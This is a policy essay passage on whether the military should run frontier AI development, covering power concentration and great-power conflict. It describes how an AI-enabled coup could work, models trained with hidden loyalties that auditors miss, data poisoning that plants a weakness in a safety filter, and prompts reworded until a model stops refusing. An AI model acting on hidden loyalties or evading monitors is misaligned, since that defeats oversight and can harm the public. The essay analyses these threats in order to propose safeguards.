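In 1946 the government already owned almost everything in dispute. It had paid for the research and built the plants, so Congress could order one agency to hand the property to another. The act promised compensation to private owners of nuclear material, but this was a minor matter at the time. Frontier AI belongs to private companies, and compensating them would be a major expense. Congress was also deciding whether to let the Army continue an existing program, whereas those who now call for a new Manhattan Project would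 create a government program where none exists.

Custody of an AI model differs from custody of a bomb because a model can be copied. When the Commission gave the Air Force a bomb, the Commission had one fewer. A civilian AI agency could give the armed forces a model and still keep it, so the military's need for quick access is a weaker reason to let it take over development. But copies are harder to supervise. Eisenhower personally approved the number of weapons he sent to each region, and inspectors could count them. A president who authorized one copy of a model's weights could not easily verify that there was still only one.

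The greatest difference between AI today and atomic energy in 1946 is the civilian market. Nobody was selling atomic energy to the public then, and Congress wrote in the act that the technology's effect on society could not yet be determined. Congress could therefore accept delay. Before licensing a commercial use, the Commission had to send Congress a report through the president and wait 90 days. The same rule for AI would delay products that people already use at work. Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a capable model that anyone can use and improve. The power to approve releases, which hardly mattered for bombs, would be one of the most important powers over AI. Experience in guarding weapons would not prepare an army to decide what a hospital or a software company may do with a model.

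The analogy works best for scarce materials. The Commission owned all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and licensed transfers of uranium ore once it left the ground. A government could try to control advanced chips in a similar way. The act also had a forerunner of today's compute thresholds. Conant had asked in July 1945 for a measurable limit that would leave university research unrestricted. The act let private laboratories own nuclear facilities too small to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time.

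A compute threshold would be harder to maintain. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a limit that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some the next. Chips also have many ordinary uses, and running a finished model takes far fewer of them than training it. One country's controls also cannot stop another from building its own supply, as the Soviet test showed three years after the act. Still, rationing chips could slow the spread of frontier training within a country. The Commission's methods of control (licenses, inspections and required reports) did not depend on military command.

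## Concentration of economic and lethal power

Power is concentrated when a few people can decide important matters for everyone else and nobody can stop them. Frontier AI could concentrate both economic and lethal power. Economic power belongs to whoever sells AI labor, sets its price and can withhold it. Lethal power belongs to whoever commands soldiers and, increasingly, weapons that AI helps to direct. In the United States today, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI hold the economic power, and the Pentagon, which buys AI labor from them, holds the lethal power. A common objection to military control of frontier AI is that it would give the military both.

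The president already commands the armed forces, so a frontier AI project anywhere in the executive branch, even in the Commerce Department, would put economic and lethal power under one person. A military project would also combine them at a lower level, under the defense secretary, who could have a model trained and sent to combat units without asking any other department. If a civilian agency trained the model, the agency's head would first have to hand it over, and could stall, resign in public or go to Congress. The president could fire an agency head who resisted, but that would take time and people would notice.

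### What AI labor is worth

Anthropic's annualized revenue, meaning its recent sales scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue was lower, at about $50 billion at the end of November, and had barely moved in two months, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). But OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

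An army that ran the country's only frontier lab would decide which hospitals, banks, newspapers and law firms got the best model, and on what terms. It could hurt a hostile newspaper without closing it, by leaving it with a worse model than its competitors. Today, a customer that Anthropic turns away can go to OpenAI or Google.

An army that earned income by selling AI labor might also depend less on Congress for money. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund armies for more than two years at a time, so that they must regularly ask for more. Anthropic's annualized revenue equals more than two-fifths of the roughly $186 billion that the US Army requested for 2025. Revenue is not profit, and EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The law offers some protection by normally requiring federal agencies to pay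 what they earn into the Treasury. But Congress can grant exceptions, and a lab that needs to buy chips quickly would have a plausible case for one.

### Forethought's three mechanisms

Forethought identifies three ways merging the Western labs would concentrate power: rival labs would disappear, the rest of the world would lose access to advanced AI, and the combined project would merge with the executive branch.

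When the rivals disappear, the surviving project gets their chips and researchers and escapes their scrutiny. It also no longer has to win customers by guaranteeing that its models serve them rather than the developer.

Access suffers because competition makes companies sell better models sooner and at lower prices. A single project could keep its best model to itself without losing customers to a rival. Private labs also hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but a lab that does so for long risks losing business. An army doesn't face that risk, and it would also be reluctant to sell a model that finds weaknesses in the army's own networks.

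A single AI project would merge with the executive because the president has limited attention and can be close to one lab but not to five. The project would then gain the government's resources, and neither could easily act as a check on the other. For an ordinary merged company, this might take years of contracts and personal contact. Under military control, it would be complete on the first day, because the project's head would report to the defense secretary, who reports to the president.

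A merger would add less to the concentration of power if one private lab were going to pull far ahead anyway. Forethought doubts that such a lead is inevitable, partly because a second developer has a reason to enter a market whose revenues are more than twice the cost of training.

### How an AI-enabled coup could work

*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025) begins with how people stage coups without AI. Coup plotters need a lot of help. Officers have to pass on orders, soldiers have to occupy buildings, and officials have to keep the state running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone.

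In a recent example from South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers got inside anyway and voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited that quick vote to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

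*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people, even in an established democracy. The report names three dangers: AI systems that replace the people a leader needs, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable models. In a military project, these dangers could build on one another.

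1. The armed forces automate drones, logistics, intelligence and planning, for ordinary military reasons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects commanders to conclude that AI should replace human operators, because it is faster and perhaps cheaper, and because refusing it may look irresponsible.
2. Someone decides whom these systems obey. If they obey the head of the organization whatever the law says, that person no longer needs the consent of many soldiers or officials.
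3. If open obedience of this kind would cause alarm, a few people with access to training give the models a hidden loyalty instead. Those models then help to train their successors and can pass the loyalty on.
4. The same few people keep the best models for themselves and use thousands of copies to plan the seizure, find weaknesses in opponents' networks and design weapons. They recruit hardly any human conspirators, so there are few people to leak the plan.
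5. They act. The automated units obey, AI systems replace the officials who walk out, and nobody outside has a comparable model with which to resist.

A company's executives could attempt much of this, but they would first have to get their models into an army they don't control, whereas a military project would already be part of one. Most of the early steps would also have an innocent explanation in a military project, because its commanders would want automation, secrecy and exclusive access anyway.

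No country's forces could hold a city today without people, who still do most of that work. Legislatures therefore have some time to act, though perhaps not much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. It lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

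### The evidence on hidden loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without anyone telling its operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state, an executive at an AI company or a general. "Loyalty" here refers to the model's behavior, not to feelings.

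*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts secret loyalties by how often they operate and how much they let the model do. In the simplest kind, a particular password makes the model insert a particular flaw into a program. In the most complex kind, the model treats every task as a possible opportunity to help its principal and works out for itself what would help most. A coup would probably need something closer to the complex kind, because nobody can plan every step of a seizure of power in advance.

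Researchers have so far built only the simple kind. In 2026 Lamerton and Roger retrained Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model, to favor a principal under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic resources couldn't tell it from a normal model when they could only question it and read its answers. Direct interrogation never worked, even when the auditors knew the broad structure of the loyalty. It isn't yet known whether anyone can build the broader kind with current methods.

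The best-known case of a working AI product deferring to its owner's views may have been an accident. In July 2025 users found that xAI's Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behavior unintended and said it happened because the model could identify who had made it. Grok models now run on classified Pentagon networks. Nobody has shown that the behavior persists there, but outsiders found it because the public could use the model, which it can't do on those networks.

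Monitoring could limit the damage by confining a disloyal model to small, subtle actions. But whoever controls the main model's training may also control the monitor. The summary cites an experiment in which 32 corrupted training examples were enough to put a hidden weakness into a safety filter. It advises governments to buy from several vendors and to get their testing tools from someone other than the model's maker. If a military project merged the country's developers, the government could not buy from several domestic vendors. Independent testing tools would have to be required by law, because a single project would naturally build its own.

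### A thousand soldiers or a thousand copies

Suppose a leader gives an unlawful order to 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that none refuses is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Now suppose the leader gives the order to 1,000 drones that run copies of a single model, and the model refuses 1% of such orders. If we assume that the copies all react alike because they have the same weights, there is a 99% chance that all 1,000 comply.

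The average number of refusals is ten in both cases. Roughly ten soldiers refuse almost every time, while no drones refuse in 99 cases out of 100 and a thousand refuse in the remaining one.

The example is less one-sided than it first appears, because if ten soldiers refuse, the other 990 can still surround a parliament. If the order fails only when more than 50 refuse, independent soldiers will almost never stop it, whereas the drones will stop it 1% of the time.

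| Who receives the order | Chance that none refuses | Chance that more than 50 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 soldiers, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 copies of one model that refuses 1% of such orders | 99% | 1% |
| 200 copies each of five independent models that refuse 1% | 95% | 5% |
| 1,000 copies of one model that refuses 99% of such orders | 1% | 99% |

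Soldiers influence one another. They share officers, training and propaganda, so they may all obey together, but refusal can also spread. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes military coups as coordination games in which officers try to join the side they expect to win, so a few conspicuous refusals can change what everyone else does. Most of the protection in a human army probably comes from this, because a leader can't know beforehand whether ten soldiers or a whole division will refuse.

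A leader who plans to give an illegal order can test beforehand whether a model will obey it. He can give the model the order in a simulation, reword it until the model stops refusing, or have the model retrained, and the model will not remember the attempt. Sounding out people is much riskier. If he approaches 20 officers and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting him, the chance that at least one does so is 64%.

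The copies would differ somewhat in practice because they would face different situations and receive different instructions, but the last row of the table shows that the model's refusal rate matters far more than the number of copies. A model that reliably refused to help overthrow the government would be a better safeguard than the soldiers in the example. Whoever commands training decides the refusal rate. Judging from the records Biddle obtained, the military has so far wanted fewer refusals. It has good operational reasons for this, but a commander with worse reasons would also ask for fewer refusals.

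### Sole authority over nuclear weapons

The president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch already concentrates great lethal power in one person. Officers confirm that a launch order comes from the president, but not that it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

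Trusting one person with nuclear weapons is a poor precedent for trusting the same person with frontier AI, because nuclear weapons are almost useless for ruling one's own country. A president can't use a warhead to arrest a judge, watch a journalist or run a ministry whose staff have walked out. A general-purpose model could help with all three, a little every day, without many people noticing. A nuclear launch order also still passes through human crews, whereas automation could remove the people who would otherwise carry out a leader's orders.

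The usual justification for giving a president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is that there might be only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so there is time to get a second signature, or one from another branch of government. The need for speed might justify sole authority over some uses of a model in battle, but it doesn't justify letting one person decide alone what the model will refuse or who else may have it.

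### Private labs concentrate power too

Defenders of a government project can reply that a few companies with unelected executives already dominate frontier AI. Frazier (2024), in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, warned that military demand would entrench these companies, because a Pentagon in a hurry buys from whoever has a working model and smaller labs are too far behind to bid. He compared this with the government's dependence on Boeing, one of only three companies then competing to launch national security satellites. On this view, private development also ties economic power to lethal power, through military contracts.

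Outsourcing could also let executives gain control of military force. If one company supplied the model that ran most of the armed forces' drones, the model's hidden loyalty to the company's chief executive would be more dangerous than any market share. In this respect, the D.C. Circuit majority's concern about a developer that shapes each new model through training is reasonable, whatever one thinks of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Training the models inside the military would remove this opportunity for executives but leave it open to the project's own commanders, with fewer competitors able to catch them. Frazier's remedy was more bidders, and the Pentagon has moved in that direction since May by signing up eight companies.

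The constitutional part of the reply is stronger than critics usually admit. The First Amendment binds the government but not private companies, so a company can generally drop a customer whose politics it dislikes, while an army that sold AI to the public could not lawfully do so. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon for retaliation because the Pentagon is part of the government.

People can enforce those rights only if they can find out that someone has violated them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists, couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their own communications. A newspaper that suspected the army of giving it a deliberately weakened model would face the same difficulty. The law against using soldiers as police would not help much either, because it restricts what troops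 do themselves, and other statutes let the military share equipment and information with the police.

Courts also depend on the executive branch to enforce their orders. If Anthropic defied a judge, federal marshals could enter its offices, but if a military AI project defied one, the judge would have to rely on the president to discipline his own forces. A company has fewer constitutional duties than the military, but the state can enforce them without having to police itself.

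### The norms of professional armies

American officers swear an oath to the Constitution, and Aschenbrenner credits such norms with keeping them from seizing power. No AI company has had time to build comparable traditions. If the army and an AI company had to hold dangerous power with the same staff and technology, there would be a good case for trusting the army more.

But those norms are held by people, and automation reduces the number of people whose agreement a commander needs. A drone pilot's oath gives no protection once the Air Force no longer needs a pilot. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. It suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in command, since even a hostile officer may show some compassion.

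American policy, as quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is a weak barrier to automation. One officer who approves a mission for a thousand drones may satisfy it, even though a thousand soldiers sent on the same mission could each have refused.

### Law-following models

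If machines replace soldiers, perhaps they could also refuse orders, as soldiers sometimes do. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents refuse to break important laws even when their principals, the people they work for, tell them to. The paper calls agents that lack this restraint "AI henchmen". Similarly, in its published constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

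*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and that the company told *Time* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The military may therefore get the models with the least training on the constitution, even though it has more weapons than any other customer.

It is hard to train a model to follow the law of war. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that in every attack, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, keep civilian harm proportionate and take feasible precautions. Lawyers argue for months over single strikes, while a military AI system may have to act without communications and faster than its commander can intervene. A model that refused whenever it was unsure would be useless in war, so commanders have good reason to object to broad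 built-in restraints.

A narrower rule would restrict the military much less. The model could refuse to help use force against the legislature, the courts or voters, and to help anyone hide a loyalty in another model. Such orders almost never come up when fighting a foreign enemy. But a leader could get around the rule by telling the model that the building under attack is full of terrorists, or that the operation is an exercise, and the model might have no independent way to check. Someone who holds the weights could even more easily retrain the model to ignore the rule.

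Training a model to follow the law is therefore only as reliable as the control over that training. Congress could require approval from officials outside the chain of command for any change to the model's refusals of unlawful orders, and require testers not employed by the project to check each new version before deployment. A military project could work under these rules, but its commanders would have to accept that their authority to use the model doesn't include authority to change everything about it.

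### Divided command and legislative oversight

Another approach is to limit what the project controls. Forethought suggests that a centralized project could do only pre-training and safety testing, and share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would refine them and compete to sell access. The law could also restrict the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby. These limits mainly guard against the concentration of economic power. A military would find the sharing rule the hardest to accept, because it would give the public something close to its best weapon.

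Forethought proposes that, in a world with several labs, the leading lab sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the effective compute of the largest training runs was growing more than tenfold a year, or about thirtyfold counting improvements made after pre-training. At those rates, the rule would limit the leader's advantage to between eight months and a year. This is better protection than a promise of good behavior because competitors would have the models themselves. They would also need enough chips to run them, which is one reason the same paper recommends spreading data centers across many democratic countries.

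Command within the armed forces could be divided too. One service might hold the weights while a civilian agency controlled training, or different services might have to use models from different developers. The third row of the table shows that five independent models offer only slightly more protection than one if all have low refusal rates. Independence helps more against hidden loyalties, since a conspirator would have to corrupt several developers' training.

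Congress has the strongest formal powers. It can set conditions on the project's money, confirm its leaders and call them to testify, but it works slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, a committee that holds a hearing every three months would in effect hold one every two and a half years. Legislators could use AI to keep up, provided their models didn't come from the project they were supervising.

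### Would the checks bind a strong project?

Forethought says it has seen no plan that is nearly robust enough to stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances once it has become very powerful. Its main reason is that checks on a single project are a matter of policy. If the project broke a rule by no longer sharing its models, someone else would have to be able and willing to enforce that rule, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses its customers to a rival even if no official objects.

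Safeguards that rely on the project's cooperation, such as reports, internal boards and promises about training, would probably work well at first and fail when they mattered most. They are still worth having, because most misconduct falls well short of a coup and many officials obey rules they could break. Safeguards that leave real power with others should last longer. Other developers could keep models of nearly the same quality, Congress could keep control of the money, and enough human soldiers could remain in the chain of command that a leader would have to worry they might refuse orders.

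A military project could take those things back more easily than a civilian one. It would already have the force, and secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to see how strong it had become. It could also describe each exception as a wartime necessity, much as the armed forces did when they gradually took custody of the atomic stockpile. Congress would have to write the safeguards into law before the project became strong, and make the project's access to chips and money depend on complying with them. If Congress waited for clear evidence of abuse, it might no longer be able to enforce the safeguards.

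## How a military project could provoke a rival state

A military AI project would also affect foreign governments, which could not restrain it through votes, courts or budgets. They would have to judge from outside what the project could do and what its commanders intended. If they feared it would be used against them, they could speed up their own AI development, or steal from, sabotage or attack the project. Private labs already give them some reason to do all four, so the relevant question is how much military command would strengthen those reasons.

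### The security dilemma

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel less safe. The second state arms in response, the first takes this as proof of hostility, and both end up in more danger. This can happen even if both want only to be left alone, because neither can be sure of the other's intentions.

AI makes the dilemma harder to manage than missiles did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes, and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could disagree about who is ahead and go to war, each expecting to win. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

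Military control would rule out some of the innocent explanations a rival state might otherwise accept for an AI project. A company that builds a data center probably wants customers, and foreign analysts can check this against its products, prices and published research. An army would classify most of that evidence. The army would also both build and operate any model used against the rival, so the rival's spies could not watch for a company handing the model over to the military.

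However, the change might look smaller to Beijing than to Washington. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Beijing already sees private labs this way, moving one into the Pentagon would change its view less than Americans might expect. But Beijing could still doubt that a private lab serves the state, and an order putting a general in charge would remove that doubt.

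Americans may be misreading China too. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for dominance. Some of them believe it, while others, especially in the tech industry, may be exaggerating the threat. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a more mixed picture. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

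American policy is also less single-minded than it sounds. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. It has also allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. But a Chinese analyst who heard Trump declare that whoever wins AI wins, and who knew only the name of the Super Intelligence Force, might mistake the force for a military program. A real military project would be much better evidence of a race, and Chinese officials who now favor a gradual approach would find that approach harder to defend.

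### Racing, theft and sabotage

A rival state's mildest response is to speed up its own AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 points instead of 3.

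Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong because racing raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI, and the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Suppose these problems cut the reward for racing alone from 4 points to 2. A country then does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, and races only if it expects the rival to race. Each side's decision depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back, and founding a military project could destroy that trust because the rival would easily notice it.

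Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) finds a contradiction in the case for racing. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, a rival that understood this would have a very strong reason to stop the project by force. Without such an advantage, there is much less reason to race. A state can race without provoking an attack of this kind if its rival fails to notice the project or doubts that it will work. A huge military program makes both less likely, because spending on that scale suggests that the military considers the work important.

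Theft is the response governments find easiest to consider. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and Beijing has presumably considered doing the same. Stealing a model is a hostile act, but it can also reduce the danger of war, because a state that expects to copy its rival's work within months has less reason to bomb the laboratory. This complicates the security argument for military control, because if military guards kept the weights safe, the rival would lose its easiest way to keep up and force would look more attractive by comparison.

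A saboteur could corrupt training data, damage cooling equipment or recruit an engineer to introduce faults that look like ordinary bugs. A government can treat sabotage of a company as a crime and take time to investigate, but the same intrusion into a military project would be an operation against its armed forces. Officers might be unable to tell spying from preparation for sabotage, since both begin with a break-in. If their units already relied on the project's models for planning or air defense, they might mistake a failed training run for the start of a war.

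### When a state would attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining power it does not yet have. The most detailed study of this danger comes from the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They compare three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025) quotes the four variables in their framework: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The argument for attacking therefore needs four premises:

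1. The rival's AI will bring a large shift in power.
2. The rival will use that power for war or for intolerable demands.
3. An attack would stop the rival's project or delay it for long enough to matter.
4. The attack would cost less than living with the shift, which means above all that it would not start a general war.

The first premise depends on what leaders believe about AI. Burdette and Demelash find the danger greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first country's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as most technologies have, a state that is behind can expect to catch up. Rendall and colleagues add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though this is harder for a foreign leader to do if the US military has reorganized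 around it.

The second premise is about intentions. In the worst case, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", the United States would use its advantage to threaten another country's survival. They note that the military would presumably be the part of the government to do this. A commercial lab can at least say it wants to sell to as many countries as possible, whereas an armed service exists to defeat foreign forces.

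The third premise is the weakest in the case of the United States and China. Both have many data centers, and bombing them would not destroy the researchers' knowledge or copies of the weights kept elsewhere. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that no small group of sites is critical. A centralized military project could go against this advice by gathering chips and staff in one place to make them easier to guard. An army could spread its project over several bases, but each would need the same protection against spies.

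Nuclear weapons make the fourth premise hard to accept. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to prevent "ostensibly harmless activity". This is less reassuring if the activity takes place on a military base. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid an unfavorable shift in power. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at between one in three and even. That crisis was about weapons under military command, and a military AI project would resemble those weapons more closely than a company's chatbot does.

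The risk is low because all four premises have to hold. Suppose each has a 30% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all four hold is then 0.3^4, or 0.8%. If military control raised each figure to 40%, the chance would be 2.6%, about three times as high. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows how a project could greatly increase the danger of war even though peace would remain far more likely.

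Rendall and colleagues would be more worried by clear evidence that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself very quickly, or by a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An attack on Taiwan's chip factories, or a blockade, could deprive an American project of chips without an attack on American soil.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. So the country with the successful project might start the war. A plausible reason is that it would know what AGI was worth and might expect its new capabilities to make an attack easier. Under military control, the officers who held the monopoly would also advise the president on whether to defend it by force.

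### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Privately owned data centers can still be attacked in a war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying the strikes caused structural damage and interrupted power. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that they disrupted roughly 60 of Amazon's services in the region. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) lists banking and payments among the activities affected.

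Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure, and cites the Uptime Institute's judgment that the strikes were the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military uses Amazon's cloud to run the unclassified version of Claude. The military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

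The strikes came after a major American and Israeli assault on Iran and were not preventive attacks on AI development. The buildings were also in Gulf states that have no nuclear weapons. For both reasons, the strikes are poor evidence that China would start a war over a training run in Texas. They do give good reason to think that a country already at war may regard commercial computing as part of its enemy's strength, particularly when the enemy's forces are among the customers.

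Military ownership would still change a site's legal position in wartime. The law of war lets an army attack an object that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A base where an armed service trained models for its own use would clearly meet that test. A commercial data center would normally meet it only if the enemy's forces used it, and the attacker would also have to weigh the harm to civilians who depended on it. Iran's example suggests that this difference may not protect a company much, though it matters more to governments that want a legal justification for an attack. A company that rents computers to an army also loses some of its legal protection.

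### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of attack could promote stability. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin by covertly degrading training runs and, if that failed, physically attack data centers. Because each state would know that the others could do this, none would make the bid.

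Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers built far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. They also criticize the idea of a government AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project. They argue that a giant compound in the desert would be visible, open to attack and alarming to rivals.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Their intelligence would not be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state might also hope to reach superintelligence before it was attacked and then block the attack. Mazarr expects a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with both sides watching each other for ambiguous signs.

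He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction worked because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other would always have enough weapons left to retaliate, whereas MAIM relies on states being constantly ready to strike first.

Some of these objections apply less to a military project. If one organization did all of a country's frontier training at a few sites, a rival could carry out its threat without hitting hundreds of targets. But classification would make it even harder for the rival to know how far the work had progressed and when to act, which would give it a reason to act early.

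Armies know how to build hardened sites underground, and a finished one deep inside a mountain might survive anything short of a nuclear weapon, though it would still need power and cooling from outside. Construction would take years, and the rival would see that its chance to attack was running out. A buried military site could therefore be more provocative than a commercial campus during construction, but safer once complete.

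Rivals may also have reasons to cooperate instead of threatening each other. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models several versions of the AGI race as games and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology, could create conditions for cooperation to limit that spread.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would justify an attack. He proposes that both countries promise not to strike each other's AI programs, gather better intelligence on those programs, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and above all make their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning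 the race or slowing it. None of these measures requires the military to train the models, though it would have to help defend the data centers.

### The prize that justifies a first strike

A simple formula shows why nuclear deterrence works and why it might fail for AGI. It comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which models two states in a race to deploy AGI. In a nuclear standoff, a state considering a first strike needs a prize worth at least

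V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

The symbols mean:

- V* is the smallest prize that would make the strike worthwhile.
- I is the cost of carrying out the strike.
- π is the probability that the strike succeeds, meaning that it destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used.
- D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails and the enemy retaliates.

The attacker wins V with probability π, suffers D with probability 1 − π, and loses I in either case. Its expected gain is πV − (1 − π)D − I. If it does not strike, both countries survive and it gains nothing, so the strike breaks even when that expression equals zero. Solving for V gives the formula.

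Let I be 1, in arbitrary units, and π be 0.5. If D is 100, V* is (1 + 50)/0.5, or 102. If D is 1,000, V* rises to 1,002. The worse the retaliation, the larger the prize has to be, and no prize on offer may be large enough. Greater confidence in the strike reduces the prize required. With D still at 1,000, raising π to 0.9 cuts V* to about 112. An AI system that could find an enemy's submarines would therefore be dangerous even if nobody used it to build a new weapon.

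Tan argues that this restraint disappears in a race to AGI. Here π is the chance that the AGI does what its builder wants, and D is the damage from a catastrophe if it doesn't. The state that deploys first has an expected payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I. The state that waits gets no prize, but an uncontrolled AGI would ruin it too, so its expected payoff is −(1 − π)D. Both states face the same expected damage, so it doesn't affect the choice. Deploying first is better whenever V is more than I/π (2 in the example), however large D is.

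| Damage D | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI if the rival will otherwise deploy it | Prize needed to deploy AGI if the rival will wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 102 | 2 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 2 | 1,002 |

If the prize is worth between 2 and 102 in the first row, deploying has a negative expected value, but each state deploys anyway because it fears the other will. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

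The problem gets worse when a state trusts its own side more than its rival. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of staying under control and its rival's has a 40% chance. If D is 100, the state would do better to deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, because letting the rival go first would add 10 points of expected damage, while its own project costs only 1. An army convinced that it is more disciplined than its rival could easily reason this way, as some heads of private labs already do.

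### Can the loser retaliate?

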